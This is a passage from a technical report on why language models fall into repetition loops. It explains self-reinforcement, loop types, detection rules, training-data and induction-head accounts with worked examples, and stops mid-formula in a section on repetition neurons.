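# Self-reinforcing fixation loops in language model generation: how they form and how to break them

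## How a model's output becomes its next input

A large language model writes one token, which is a word or piece of a word, at a time. The program that runs the model adds each new token to the text so far and feeds the whole text back in to get the next one. The model's output therefore becomes part of its input, which is usually helpful because it keeps long answers coherent. But it can also make a word, topic, answer or manner that appears once more likely to appear again, and sometimes a model keeps returning to it for the rest of the answer or conversation. This persistent return is a fixation. A loop is a fixation in which the output itself repeats, word for word or in substance.

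*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers were already describing loops in 2018, and that loops grew milder as models got larger and training data improved. They came back with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most providers now recommend running these models with a fair amount of randomness, partly to keep them from looping.

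### One step of generation

The program first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads let every position read from the positions before it. A head computes a query for the current position, compares it with a key for each earlier token, and takes a mix of those tokens' values, weighted by how well the query matches each key. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both the heads and the network add their results to the position's vector without overwriting it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and later layers can read anything that earlier layers write to it.

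After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. If token *i* has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with logits 2 and 1. At $T=1$ they get 73% and 27%. At $T=0.5$ the gap widens to 88% and 12%, and at $T=2$ it narrows to 62% and 38%. As $T$ approaches zero the first token takes everything, which amounts to greedy decoding: always choose the likeliest token. At any higher temperature the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. A common version, top-p sampling, keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9.

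Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. The 73/27 split gives 0.84 bits, and a 99/1 split only 0.08. Low entropy is normal in places. For example, after "New" in an article about the Statue of Liberty, the next word is hardly in doubt. In a loop, though, entropy stays low. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy token by token in reasoning models and found that it dropped towards zero when the repetition began, whereas in ordinary reasoning it kept fluctuating.

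The program then appends the chosen token and starts again. It would be wasteful to recompute the keys and values of all the earlier tokens at every step, so the program stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. The new token adds one more key and one more value per head, and everything already in the cache stays available. The cache holds the user's prompt and the model's own words side by side, and attention reads both by the same arithmetic. (Some heads, called induction heads, specialise in finding an earlier copy of the current text and promoting whatever followed it.)

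Sebastian Raschka, who writes on how language models work, points out that the generation procedure picks one token at a time and never checks whether a whole paragraph has been repeated. In his example, a model has written "The main reason is" twice. The next prediction starts from a text that already contains the repeated phrase, and if the most likely continuation is to finish the phrase again, greedy decoding will do so.

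Generation normally ends in only two ways: the model produces a special end token, or the output reaches a length limit. A model that is repeating itself may never produce the end token, in which case only the limit stops it. Software faults can look much the same. Raschka lists several, including code that reads the logits at the wrong position, a cache with the wrong position numbers, and a chat format with a missing end-of-turn marker. These faults are worth ruling out first, because no theory of fixation will explain them.

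### Four ways of being stuck

The clearest recent examples come from Gemma 4, a family of Google models with public weights. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on long factual lists. With chain of thought switched on, the largest model, 31B, looped in five of eight runs when asked to name every episode of the television series *The Wire*. In a typical case, it reasoned for several hundred tokens, then wrote a phrase like "S1E6: The Detail ... no." over and over. This is a tight loop, in which the model repeats the same short token sequence verbatim until it reaches the length limit.

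The smallest model, E2B, failed differently. Asked for the 88 modern constellations in alphabetical order, in one run it got the first 47 entries mostly right, ending with Virgo, then wrote "Volans" for entries 48 to 88. This is a soft loop, in which a list or template continues in form while its entries collapse onto one answer. Volans is a real constellation, but only Vulpecula comes after it alphabetically. The model had skipped about forty names, so it reached the end of the alphabet with 41 entries still to fill.

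In a semantic loop, a model keeps repeating the same idea in different words. Pipis and colleagues gave a small reasoning model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a competition problem about pairing the letters A to L into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. The model counted the pairings correctly, then wrote that each word consists of two sorted letters and repeatedly rephrased that point. It moved on briefly, restated the goal of the problem several times, and went back to the sorted letters. By the end, the paraphrases had become a verbatim loop on "the word is the two letters in order".

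Doom looping is prolonged self-correction over a fact or step that the model cannot settle. It occurs when the model has enough tokens to keep going. Given several thousand tokens to write about *The Wire*, Gemma 4 31B could spend them all on a single episode title, proposing it, rejecting it, writing that it must be hallucinating and starting over. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* uses "doom loop" differently, for a span repeated verbatim until the context runs out, which this report calls a tight loop.

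A loop can shift gradually from one type to another. The letter-pairing trace went from a semantic loop to a tight one, and some of the doom-looping runs also ended up repeating a short correction formula. Duan and colleagues found the same order in the models' internal activations. When they grouped the sentences of a looping trace by internal representation, the sequence of groups began to cycle while the wording still varied.

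### Counting loops

Comparing how often models loop, or testing whether a remedy works, requires a definition of looping. Pipis and colleagues use an n-gram rule (an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens) that counts a response as looping if some 30-token sequence occurs in it at least 20 times. This rule is strict, and they also tested looser versions. The figures below give the share of responses that each version flags, for greedy decoding on competition mathematics. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the outputs of QwQ-32B, a larger model.

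| Sequence length | Occurrences | OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 20 | 30% | 4% |
| 10 tokens | 40 | 38% | 6% |
| 10 tokens | 20 | 59% | 16% |
| 10 tokens | 10 | 84% | 49% |

The small model loops more than seven times as often as its teacher under the strict rule, but less than twice as often under the loosest. When the researchers read responses that only the loosest rule had flagged, they found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a derivation that kept reusing one algebraic expression. The strict rule is therefore the better one here, and the large gap between the small model and its teacher is real. Changing the strict rule's sequence length from 30 tokens to 20 or 40 moves the small model's looping rate only slightly, to 33% or 29% respectively.

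Lazaridis and colleagues look at the end of the output instead. Their tail-period rule flags a tight loop when the output ends with at least three identical copies in a row of a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens. This catches loops early, because a 40-token phrase triggers the rule after 120 tokens, whereas a 30-token stretch of the same phrase takes nearly 800 tokens to occur twenty times. That is about half the length that Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for an answer in their main test. The rule misses outputs that loop in the middle and then recover.

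Neither rule would catch the constellation list, because its entry numbers change on every line, so no long sequence of tokens repeats exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues added a second test for soft loops, which strips the numbering and looks for four identical lines in a row.

They also had people check the two tests' combined verdicts, which few others in this literature have done. Reviewers who could not see the verdicts read 81 outputs and judged 44 of them repetitive. The detector had flagged 36 of those 44, a recall of 0.818. It had flagged 41 outputs in total, so its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 0.878. All eight misses contained long repeated blocks that exceeded 40 tokens or varied slightly from copy to copy. The sample deliberately mixed flagged and unflagged outputs, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. The reviewers initially agreed on only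 69 of the 81 outputs, which suggests that the line between repetitive and non-repetitive text is unclear whichever detector is used.

Two reasonable detectors can also disagree badly on the same text. Liquid AI's detector looks for repeated spans. On the 81 audited outputs, it missed far more than the detector of Lazaridis and colleagues, with a recall of 0.591, mostly because it passed over collapsed lists. Yet on 400 outputs from a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, it flagged 181 while the other detector flagged 74. Neither detector is consistently stricter, because they respond to different kinds of repetition and models differ in which kind they produce. Even with a single kind of rule, the count depends on the threshold. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) counted consecutive repeats in one fixed set of 1,780 outputs and found 309 loops with a lenient threshold and 169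 with a demanding one.

An exact-repetition rule can't detect semantic loops or doom looping at any threshold, because neither has to repeat text verbatim. On three troublesome prompts with budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the unmodified Gemma 4 26B finished normally in 14 of 48 runs and ended in a tight loop in 17. In the other 17, it was still correcting itself when the budget ran out, and an exact-repetition rule would have missed all of them. Such a rule is even less likely to catch a fixation on a topic, a tone or a wrong answer when the wording keeps changing. A low loop count is therefore poor evidence that a model rarely gets stuck, although it is good evidence that tight loops are rare.

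### Repetition that belongs there

Much repetition is correct. Raschka mentions names, punctuation, program identifiers and field names in structured data, and song choruses are another example. Detectors sometimes flag correct repetition as a loop. In eight of its runs on the constellations, the unmodified Gemma 4 31B checked its coverage of the alphabet before answering and noted "(none)" for W, X, Y and Z. Those four matching lines in a row were enough to trigger the soft-loop test, although the model went on to produce a complete list and stop.

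Chen and Wang gave two models tasks that require verbatim copying, such as writing out a sentence eight times or putting the same chorus after each verse. With ordinary sampling, the models succeeded 95% and 91% of the time. With DRY, a popular setting that penalises any token that would extend a verbatim repeat of earlier text, they succeeded only 10% and 12% of the time.

Useful repetition differs from a loop in whether the next copy serves the task. The eighth copy of a sentence does if the user asked for eight, but the forty-first "Volans" doesn't. A program usually can't test for this directly, but it can sometimes rely on facts about the task. Duan and colleagues built a set of arithmetic problems in which no answer needs more than 500 digits, so they count repeating digits as a loop only when the repetition runs past 500 tokens, which avoids flagging a long recurring decimal.

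### What starts a fixation and what keeps it going

In the constellation example, the model probably wrote "Volans" a second time because the list was near the end of the alphabet, the numbering called for another entry, and no other name was a better candidate. Those reasons don't explain the fortieth time, when the context already held dozens of identical lines and each was evidence for predicting "Volans" again. The onset and persistence of a fixation can have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

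Duan and colleagues study what triggers a loop separately from what sustains it. Chen and Wang study only when a model can get out. They start from the fact that the chance of a loop surviving several more rounds is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If every copy has a 50% chance of leading to another, the loop lasts one more round on average. If the chance is 99%, it lasts 99 more on average. A model could fall into loops often but leave them quickly, or fall into them rarely but stay until it reaches the length limit.

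Pipis and colleagues changed persistence and almost nothing else. They trained a small model on walks through a graph, where each walk could either step towards a goal or jump back to the start. In one version, one training example in a thousand was a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the next point. These examples were too rare to noticeably alter the model's behaviour early in a walk. But once the model had begun to go back and forth, the probability that it would jump back again climbed towards 1 with each round, while in the version without those examples it stayed roughly constant.

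## Why repeated text becomes more likely to repeat

Language models trained on ordinary text show the same rise in probability as the graph model that was given examples of looping. Researchers call this self-reinforcement. The more often a piece of text has occurred in the context, the more likely it is to occur again.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) brought the effect to wide attention in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue web pages for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% for human text and 0.22% for sampling from the model's full distribution. They also found that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, short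 or long, and even for phrases made of random tokens.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" conjectures that people avoid stating the obvious. Human writing therefore often departs from the most predictable wording, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. The paper doubts that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem.

### One sentence, a hundred times

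Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. Then they gave the model a sentence repeated up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

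In this test, the researchers supplied all the copies and the model generated nothing. Real loops are hard to measure because they don't always occur and often contain stray tokens or small changes between copies. Xu and colleagues also checked one real loop, in which the model kept repeating a sentence about a lunar crater, and the probability of the word "located" rose in the same way.

Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability of the sentence's $l$-th token when the context already holds $n$ complete copies, so that $p_{0,l}$ is its probability the first time round. The researchers computed three quantities for each copy and averaged them over all the sentences in a set:

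- The average token probability is the mean of $p_{n,l}$ over the tokens of the sentence.
- The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens for which $p_{n,l} > p_{0,l}$.
- The winner rate is the share of tokens that have become more probable than they were the first time and are also the model's top choice.

The winner rate matters most for greedy decoding, which repeats the whole sentence if every token in it is a winner, whether the probabilities are 0.6 or 0.99.

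In all three sets, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. The random strings have no meaning or grammar, so the only reason to expect a particular token in them is that it followed the same tokens before. As the copies accumulated, all three quantities kept rising and then levelled off.

Repetition raised the probability of a sentence faster when the sentence was more likely initially. When Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding is prone to loops for two reasons. It fills the context with likely sentences, which reinforce most strongly, and it always picks the most likely next word, which after a few copies is the next word of the same sentence. Sampling weakens both effects.

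Xu and colleagues suggested that the model learns a shortcut of finding the same words earlier in the context and copying what came next. They did not explain why training produces this shortcut, but they devised a training method, DITTO, that makes each further copy less likely.

The effect also occurs between single tokens. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that, for any two tokens, the probability of the second following the first rises steadily with the number of times the pair has occurred together. For adjacent tokens, it rose from 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. The effect was stronger in larger models, but they tend to loop less, probably because they write an unnecessary second copy less often, which leaves less repetition to reinforce.

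Recent work has found self-reinforcement in different kinds of systems. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeated the measurement on pruned language models, which have had some of their parameters removed to reduce the computation they need. As one sentence about a cemetery was repeated, the token probabilities rapidly approached their maximum. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested models that listen and speak at the same time by inserting the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up, then counting how often the model used it in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more uses in both models tested. Since the conversations gave no reason to mention purple, this is good evidence that exposure alone can make a word recur, even without a verbatim loop.

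### A catalyst in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same build-up in OpenThinker3-1.5B, the small reasoning model that got stuck on the letter-pairing problem. They plotted the probability of the model's top choice at each step of its trace on that problem and of one other trace. The probabilities looked fairly normal when the final loop began, then rose towards 1 as it went on.

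They call self-reinforcement a catalyst because it makes a loop harder to leave but need not start it. Their graph models support this, because even those trained without looping examples looped at low temperature. In one version, a model trained without these examples jumped back about 6 times per walk at a temperature of 0.2. Adding the examples raised this to about 34 and halved the share of walks that reached the goal, from 20% to 10%. On this account, the first few repeats come from errors the model learned in training, and self-reinforcement then keeps the loop going.

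Repeated text can also trap a model that didn't write it. In the second trace, the small model was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 and ran into a contradiction. Pipis and colleagues gave the text up to that point to the larger QwQ-32B, which fixed the mistake in all five greedy continuations. When they gave it the text up to a later point, where the small model had repeated the same reasoning several times and begun its final loop, all five greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop. The two points come from different stages of the problem, so the repetition may not be the only reason. Some randomness could still get the larger model out of the loop. At a temperature of 0.7, it made progress in 34 of 50 continuations, compared with 10 of 50 for the small model.

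### How a small preference becomes a trap

Suppose that at the end of a sentence a model has only two options: repeat the sentence or write something new. The logit for repeating starts 2 below the logit for something new and gains 1 with every repeat. If $g$ is the gap between the two logits, the softmax formula reduces to

$$p_{\text{repeat}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

| Repeats so far | Logit gap | Probability of repeating, T = 1 | Probability of repeating, T = 0.5 |
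|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The gap grows by the same amount each time, but the model goes from rarely repeating to nearly always repeating within four steps. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap, so it makes repeating less likely while the gap is negative and more likely once it is positive. In this example, a low temperature therefore makes the first repeats less likely. The chance of two in a row falls from 3% at $T=1$ to 0.2% at $T=0.5$, and greedy decoding would never repeat the sentence.

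Real models nevertheless loop more at low temperatures. A long answer has many points where the model could repeat earlier text, and at some of them repetition is already the most likely continuation. Greedy decoding always repeats at these points, and each extra copy makes further repetition more likely. Sampling may enter loops at more points, but it also keeps giving the model chances to leave them.

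How long a loop lasts depends heavily on the ceiling. If the gap stopped growing at 2, then at $T=1$ each copy would lead to another with probability 0.88, and the loop would last about seven more copies on average. If the gap instead kept growing by 1 with each copy, the probability would quickly approach 1, and a model that had reached a gap of 2 would have an 82% chance of never leaving the loop. Xu and colleagues did find a ceiling, so the second case is too pessimistic, but a probability ceiling very close to 1 has nearly the same effect.

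A sentence also consists of many tokens, and the model can leave the loop at any of them. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, the whole sentence repeats with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. At 0.999 per token, it repeats with probability 0.99. This small increase in per-token probability raises the average number of further copies from about 9 to about 99.

Lowering the temperature makes loops last longer. If the repeated token has probability 0.99 and a single rival has the remaining 0.01, the odds are 99 to 1, and halving the temperature squares them to about 9,800 to 1. A ten-token sentence then repeats with probability of about 0.999 and lasts for nearly a thousand more copies on average. Loops may last even longer than this, because the estimate counts any different token as an escape. The earlier copies stay in the context after a small deviation,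 so the model can resume copying them, as it does in real loops with stray tokens between the copies.

### Training text or trained network?

People rarely repeat whole sentences. In Wikitext-103, only about 0.02% of sentences are the same as the one before. Yet models trained on such text readily repeat themselves, and researchers disagree about whether the cause is the training text or the network.

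Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blamed language itself. They simplified a language model to a Markov chain, in which each word depends only on the word before it. In such a chain, they argued, the danger comes from high-inflow words, which many other words predict as their successor. The inflow of a word $j$ is the sum

$$\text{inflow}(j) = \sum_i p(j \mid i)$$

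over all words $i$ that could come before it. If many routes lead back to the same word, the chain will keep returning there and can start the same phrase again. Fu and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much a chain repeats, and the limit rises with inflow. As a remedy, they merged pairs such as "involved in" into single units, which removes some of these routes. The share of repeated word sequences fell to 15.6%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary top-p sampling.

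A Markov chain can explain why a model returns to a word, but it can't explain self-reinforcement. Its next word depends only on the last one, so the fiftieth return is exactly as likely as the second. Fu and colleagues extended their result to models with longer memories by treating the difference from a Markov chain as small random deviations that average to zero. The deviations caused by self-reinforcement don't average to zero, because every copy raises the probability of another.

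The best evidence that training text contributes to repetition comes from Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how often two-word sequences recurred within them, split each collection into six equal parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and greedy decoding produced more than ten times as much repetition as the training data contained.

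That is a correlation, and repetitive passages may differ from others in other ways. So the researchers also trained models on the full collections while hiding repeated word sequences from attention 60% of the time, which made copying harder to learn. The table shows their results on Wikitext-103 with greedy decoding. Lower perplexity means a model predicts real text better.

| Training | Repeated two-word sequences | Perplexity |
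|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Hiding randomly chosen words | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Hiding repeated words | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – |

Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words helped much less, so repeated words in the training text matter. The higher perplexity suggests that models learn from them because copying helps predict text. A person or place named at the start of an article, for example, will probably come up again. Li and colleagues found that hiding the earlier occurrence of a topic word made ordinary GPT-2 noticeably worse at predicting the later one, whereas hiding earlier occurrences of grammatical words made no difference. Loops may therefore be a side effect of learning to copy words that are likely to recur.

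Li and colleagues argue that their explanation also covers the others. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were repeated in the text helped nearly as much as merging all of them, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse. They also consider self-reinforcement a by-product of learning from repetition. Their evidence for this is weaker, consisting mainly of sample outputs in which the specially trained model avoids endless loops. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they didn't measure how the model's probabilities change from copy to copy.

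Using larger models only partly solved the problem, much as Holtzman and colleagues had expected. In the OPT family, repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but little beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a lot.

The network may also play a role. Hiding repeated words during training works by preventing the network from learning to copy, so repetition in the training text leads to looping through what the network learns. The disagreement is over how far the training text alone determines whether a model loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B gives reason to doubt that the text alone is enough, because it loops far more often than QwQ-32B, whose outputs it was trained on.

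### A census of seventeen models

A better test would compare different networks trained on the same text. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, did this with existing models. The method gives a model two random tokens and takes its top choice for the next one. It then drops the oldest token, feeds in the latest two, and repeats:

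$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \, p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Some of these sequences end at a fixed point, a token that the model keeps repeating forever. Vera Zúñiga ran each of 17 models from 96 random starts and called a model a funnel if at least 30% of starts ended at a fixed point and at least 30% ended at the same token. Eight of the models, from seven model families, were funnels.

The most informative comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two model families that share a basic design and were both trained on the Pile, a large text collection.

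| Model | Parameters | Most common endpoint | Starts ending there | Starts ending at a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M | newline | 79% | 80% |
| Pythia | 160M | newline | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia | 410M | newline | 45% | 46% |
| Pythia | 1B | newline | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-Neo | 125M | "side" | 46% | 5% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3B | newline | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7B | newline | 59% | 4% |

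Every Pythia model is a funnel and no GPT-Neo model is. The two larger GPT-Neo models reach the newline token more often than most Pythia models do, but their sequences move on from it, while Pythia's stay there. Vera Zúñiga interprets this to mean that the training text determines where sequences go, and some property of the network determines whether they stay. The census doesn't identify that property.

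One Pythia model was also trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. It was still a funnel, with 43% of starts ending at a fixed point instead of 46%. This is weak evidence, because the cleaned collection was smaller and much of it was used twice in training, which reintroduced repetition. Vera Zúñiga tested whether the endpoints were high-inflow words. Compared with words of similar frequency, the endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one of the 13 models that could be tested. Its inflow was very high in 12 of the 13, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway. This fits with Li and colleagues' finding that inflow matters mainly where it overlaps with repetition.

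The census has serious limits, most of which Vera Zúñiga points out. It compares finished models without changing how they were trained, so it can't overturn Li and colleagues' experiments. Pythia and GPT-Neo may differ in training schedule, data order and much else besides network design. Pythia is also the only funnel family among those trained on the Pile, so the contrast depends on one family.

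The results also depend on giving the model almost no context. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window from two tokens to 16, the share of starts ending at a fixed point fell to zero in four of six models. A companion paper, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), found that putting the same short text in front pushed four models towards having no fixed points and two towards having almost only fixed points.

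Self-reinforcement also can't occur with a two-token window. The model receives the same two tokens after fifty newlines as after two, so the probability of another newline can't have grown. The census therefore shows which tokens can repeat without self-reinforcement, but not whether Pythia and GPT-Neo differ in how strongly they reinforce repetition. Running Xu and colleagues' test on both families with longer contexts would address the dispute more directly.

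## The attention heads and neurons that copy earlier text

Induction heads are the attention heads that carry out the copying shortcut Xu and colleagues proposed. They also support in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists ten film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model has to continue a pattern it has only just read. A remedy for loops that weakens copying could therefore damage in-context learning too.

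### How an induction head works

Suppose a story mentions Mayor Osei, an invented character, and several sentences later the model has just written "Mayor" again. Call "Mayor" A and "Osei" B, and treat each as one token. The context then has the form A B ... A, and nothing in the training text favours B as the next token. Two attention heads in different layers produce it together:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head reads from the position just before the current one. At B it reads A, and it adds a mark to B's residual stream that amounts to "the token before this one was A".
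2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A computes a query that matches this mark. B's key now contains the mark, so the head gives B most of its attention.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B into the residual stream at the second A, which raises B's logit.

The meaning of the tokens plays no part in this, so self-reinforcement can occur even in random strings.

Once the model has written B, the context contains A B twice. The next time A occurs, two positions match the query, and after ten copies ten positions do. A simplified calculation shows the effect on attention. Suppose a matching position gets $e^s$ times the weight of any other position, the repeated sentence has $L$ tokens, and $m$ other tokens came before the first copy. After $n$ copies, the matching positions together receive the share

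$$a(n) = \frac{n e^s}{n e^s + m + n(L-1)}$$

For a ten-token sentence, 400 earlier tokens and a match that counts 100 times as much as a non-match, the share grows as follows:

| Completed copies | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on matching positions | 20% | 32% | 53% | 67% | 78% | 85% |

The share can't exceed 92% because every copy also adds nine positions that don't match. Xu and colleagues measured token probabilities that follow a curve of roughly the same shape, although a real model combines many heads and layers.

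In a loop, all the matching positions hold the same token, so they raise the same logit. In ordinary text, a common word like "the" also appears many times, but different words follow it, so the head's effect is spread over many logits.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* helps explain why training produces the shortcut. A simple equation using batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Their formation also depends strongly on how often and how reliably word pairs recur in the training text. This dependence is probably part of why Li and colleagues could reduce looping by hiding repeated words during training.

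### The toxicity account

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that loops occur when induction heads dominate the output and keep the other heads from influencing it. Wang and colleagues asked five instruction-tuned models to write one token a set number of times, from 2 to 512. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. They mostly wrote too many copies, and the excess grew dramatically with the requested number. Because the errors ran mainly in one direction, Wang and colleagues attribute them to a loss of control rather than poor counting. With rare tokens, however, the models often stopped too early. A long run of one word can also make a model drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large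 Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that before this drift, the repetition disrupts attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive much attention whatever their content.

To find the heads involved in copying, Wang and colleagues used activation patching, which takes a component's output from one run of a model and inserts it into another. Each test text was a string of random tokens containing the pattern A B ... A, and the researchers ran the model in three ways:

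- In the clean run, the model reads the text, and they save the output of every head.
- In the corrupted run, a random token replaces B, so the model has no B to copy.
- In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted text again, but one head's output comes from the clean run.

If the logit of B recovers in the patched run, that head carries information that the model uses for copying. The causal importance of a head is the share of the lost logit that it restores:

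$$I = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}(B) - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}(B)}{\ell_{\text{clean}}(B) - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}(B)}$$

If B's logit is 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 4 in the patched run, the head's importance is 2/8, or 0.25.

Wang and colleagues labelled the top 2% of heads by this score induction heads. They then defined a toxicity ratio, which is these heads' share of the total importance of all heads at a given step:

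$$\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{\text{induction heads}} |I^{(t)}|}{\sum_{\text{all heads}} |I^{(t)}|}$$

A step is called toxic if the ratio is at least 0.65. In a model with 1,000 heads, that would mean 20 heads account for at least 65% of the influence.

Wang and colleagues tested five models for over-repetition but tracked the ratio only in Qwen2.5-7B, over 512 generated tokens. It rose sharply when the task was to repeat a token 512 times and stayed fairly low on two sets of exam-style questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had chosen the heads for their influence on a copying task and then told the model to copy. The ratio would probably be high even in a model that stopped correctly at 512, so a high ratio can't by itself explain why a model fails to stop.

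The account also needs dominance to persist once it begins. Wang and colleagues state this as a lemma, $\mathbb{E}[\tau_{t+1}] \ge \tau_t$, meaning that the ratio is not expected to fall after a toxic step. Their proof is only an informal argument that dominant induction heads favour continuing existing patterns, which lowers the entropy of the next prediction and makes copying an even better strategy. This is plausible and consistent with self-reinforcement, but it doesn't derive the inequality. A second lemma, about how fast entropy falls, has a more detailed proof, but it assumes that every token in the vocabulary was equally likely one step earlier, which can't be true in the middle of a loop.

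Wang and colleagues' remedy provides better evidence that induction heads help to sustain repetition. They divided these heads' output by $\log(t+2)$, where $t$ is the generation step, which leaves about a sixth of it by step 512. By their formula, this would reduce a toxicity ratio of 0.65 to 0.23. When asked for 512 copies, Qwen2.5-7B no longer ran on to the length limit. They write that it followed the requested counts accurately, but their results show 118.9 copies for this setting, so the remedy seems to have stopped the repetition much too early. Dividing by $t$ instead gave 186.7 copies, and halving the heads' output throughout failed to stop the model.

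It raised perplexity on general prediction only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25. Wang and colleagues warn that stronger scaling impairs in-context learning, but they report no in-context learning scores for it. The divisor also grows with the length of the answer, whether or not the model is repeating anything, so the heads would be weak late in a long answer even if it has to refer back to its beginning.

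### Loops that start in ordinary text

Following an instruction to copy is different from sliding into a loop. Experiments with Pythia models suggest that the two also work differently inside the network. In one condition, the models continued natural text from the Pile, and in the other, the prompt set up copying as a pattern to follow. Pythia-1.4B, the main model, began to repeat itself after 82.5% of the natural texts and after every copying prompt. The repeated stretch was typically about 25 tokens long. By then the outputs looked alike, but the measurements behind them did not:

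| | Natural text | Copying prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the repeated tokens | High from the early rounds | Low at first, then up sharply around the second round |
| Active attention heads | Many, across the network | A few |
| Development in training | Appears early, with no defined circuit | Relies on heads that specialise gradually |

The right-hand column shows what induction heads should produce. They can't match anything until the context contains a first copy, so confidence should start low and rise after that copy appears. In natural text, however, the model was already confident before there was much to copy, and its attention fell disproportionately on tokens that carry little information. One interpretation is that the model falls back on repetition when it can't find anything relevant in the context.

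After several rounds of a copying prompt, top-p sampling produced nearly the same repeated text as greedy decoding, even with a high threshold. The repeated text varied more when the prompt was natural text.

These results limit what any single circuit can explain. Wang and colleagues' prompts all ask for copying, so their findings may apply only to the right-hand column. Suppressing a few copying heads might stop a model from repeating text more times than requested, but the model could still loop when writing an ordinary essay.

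The separation isn't complete, however. In later rounds, confidence was high in both conditions and head activity in the natural condition levelled off or declined, so a loop that starts as a fallback may continue partly by copying. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, relied on the same two heads in both conditions. The largest, Pythia-6.9B, behaved much like the 1.4B model, but its head measurements are less reliable because they used reduced numerical precision. The evidence for natural text consists of probabilities, head activity and responses to sampling. A few heads could still matter more than the rest despite the diffuse pattern of activity, and switching heads off during a natural loop would test this.

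### Repetition neurons

Each layer's feed-forward network contains many thousands of neurons, each of which produces one number at every position. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active during repetition. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3-1.8B. A text qualified if a sequence of ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They placed the onset at the start of the second occurrence and gave each neuron $n$ the score

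$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

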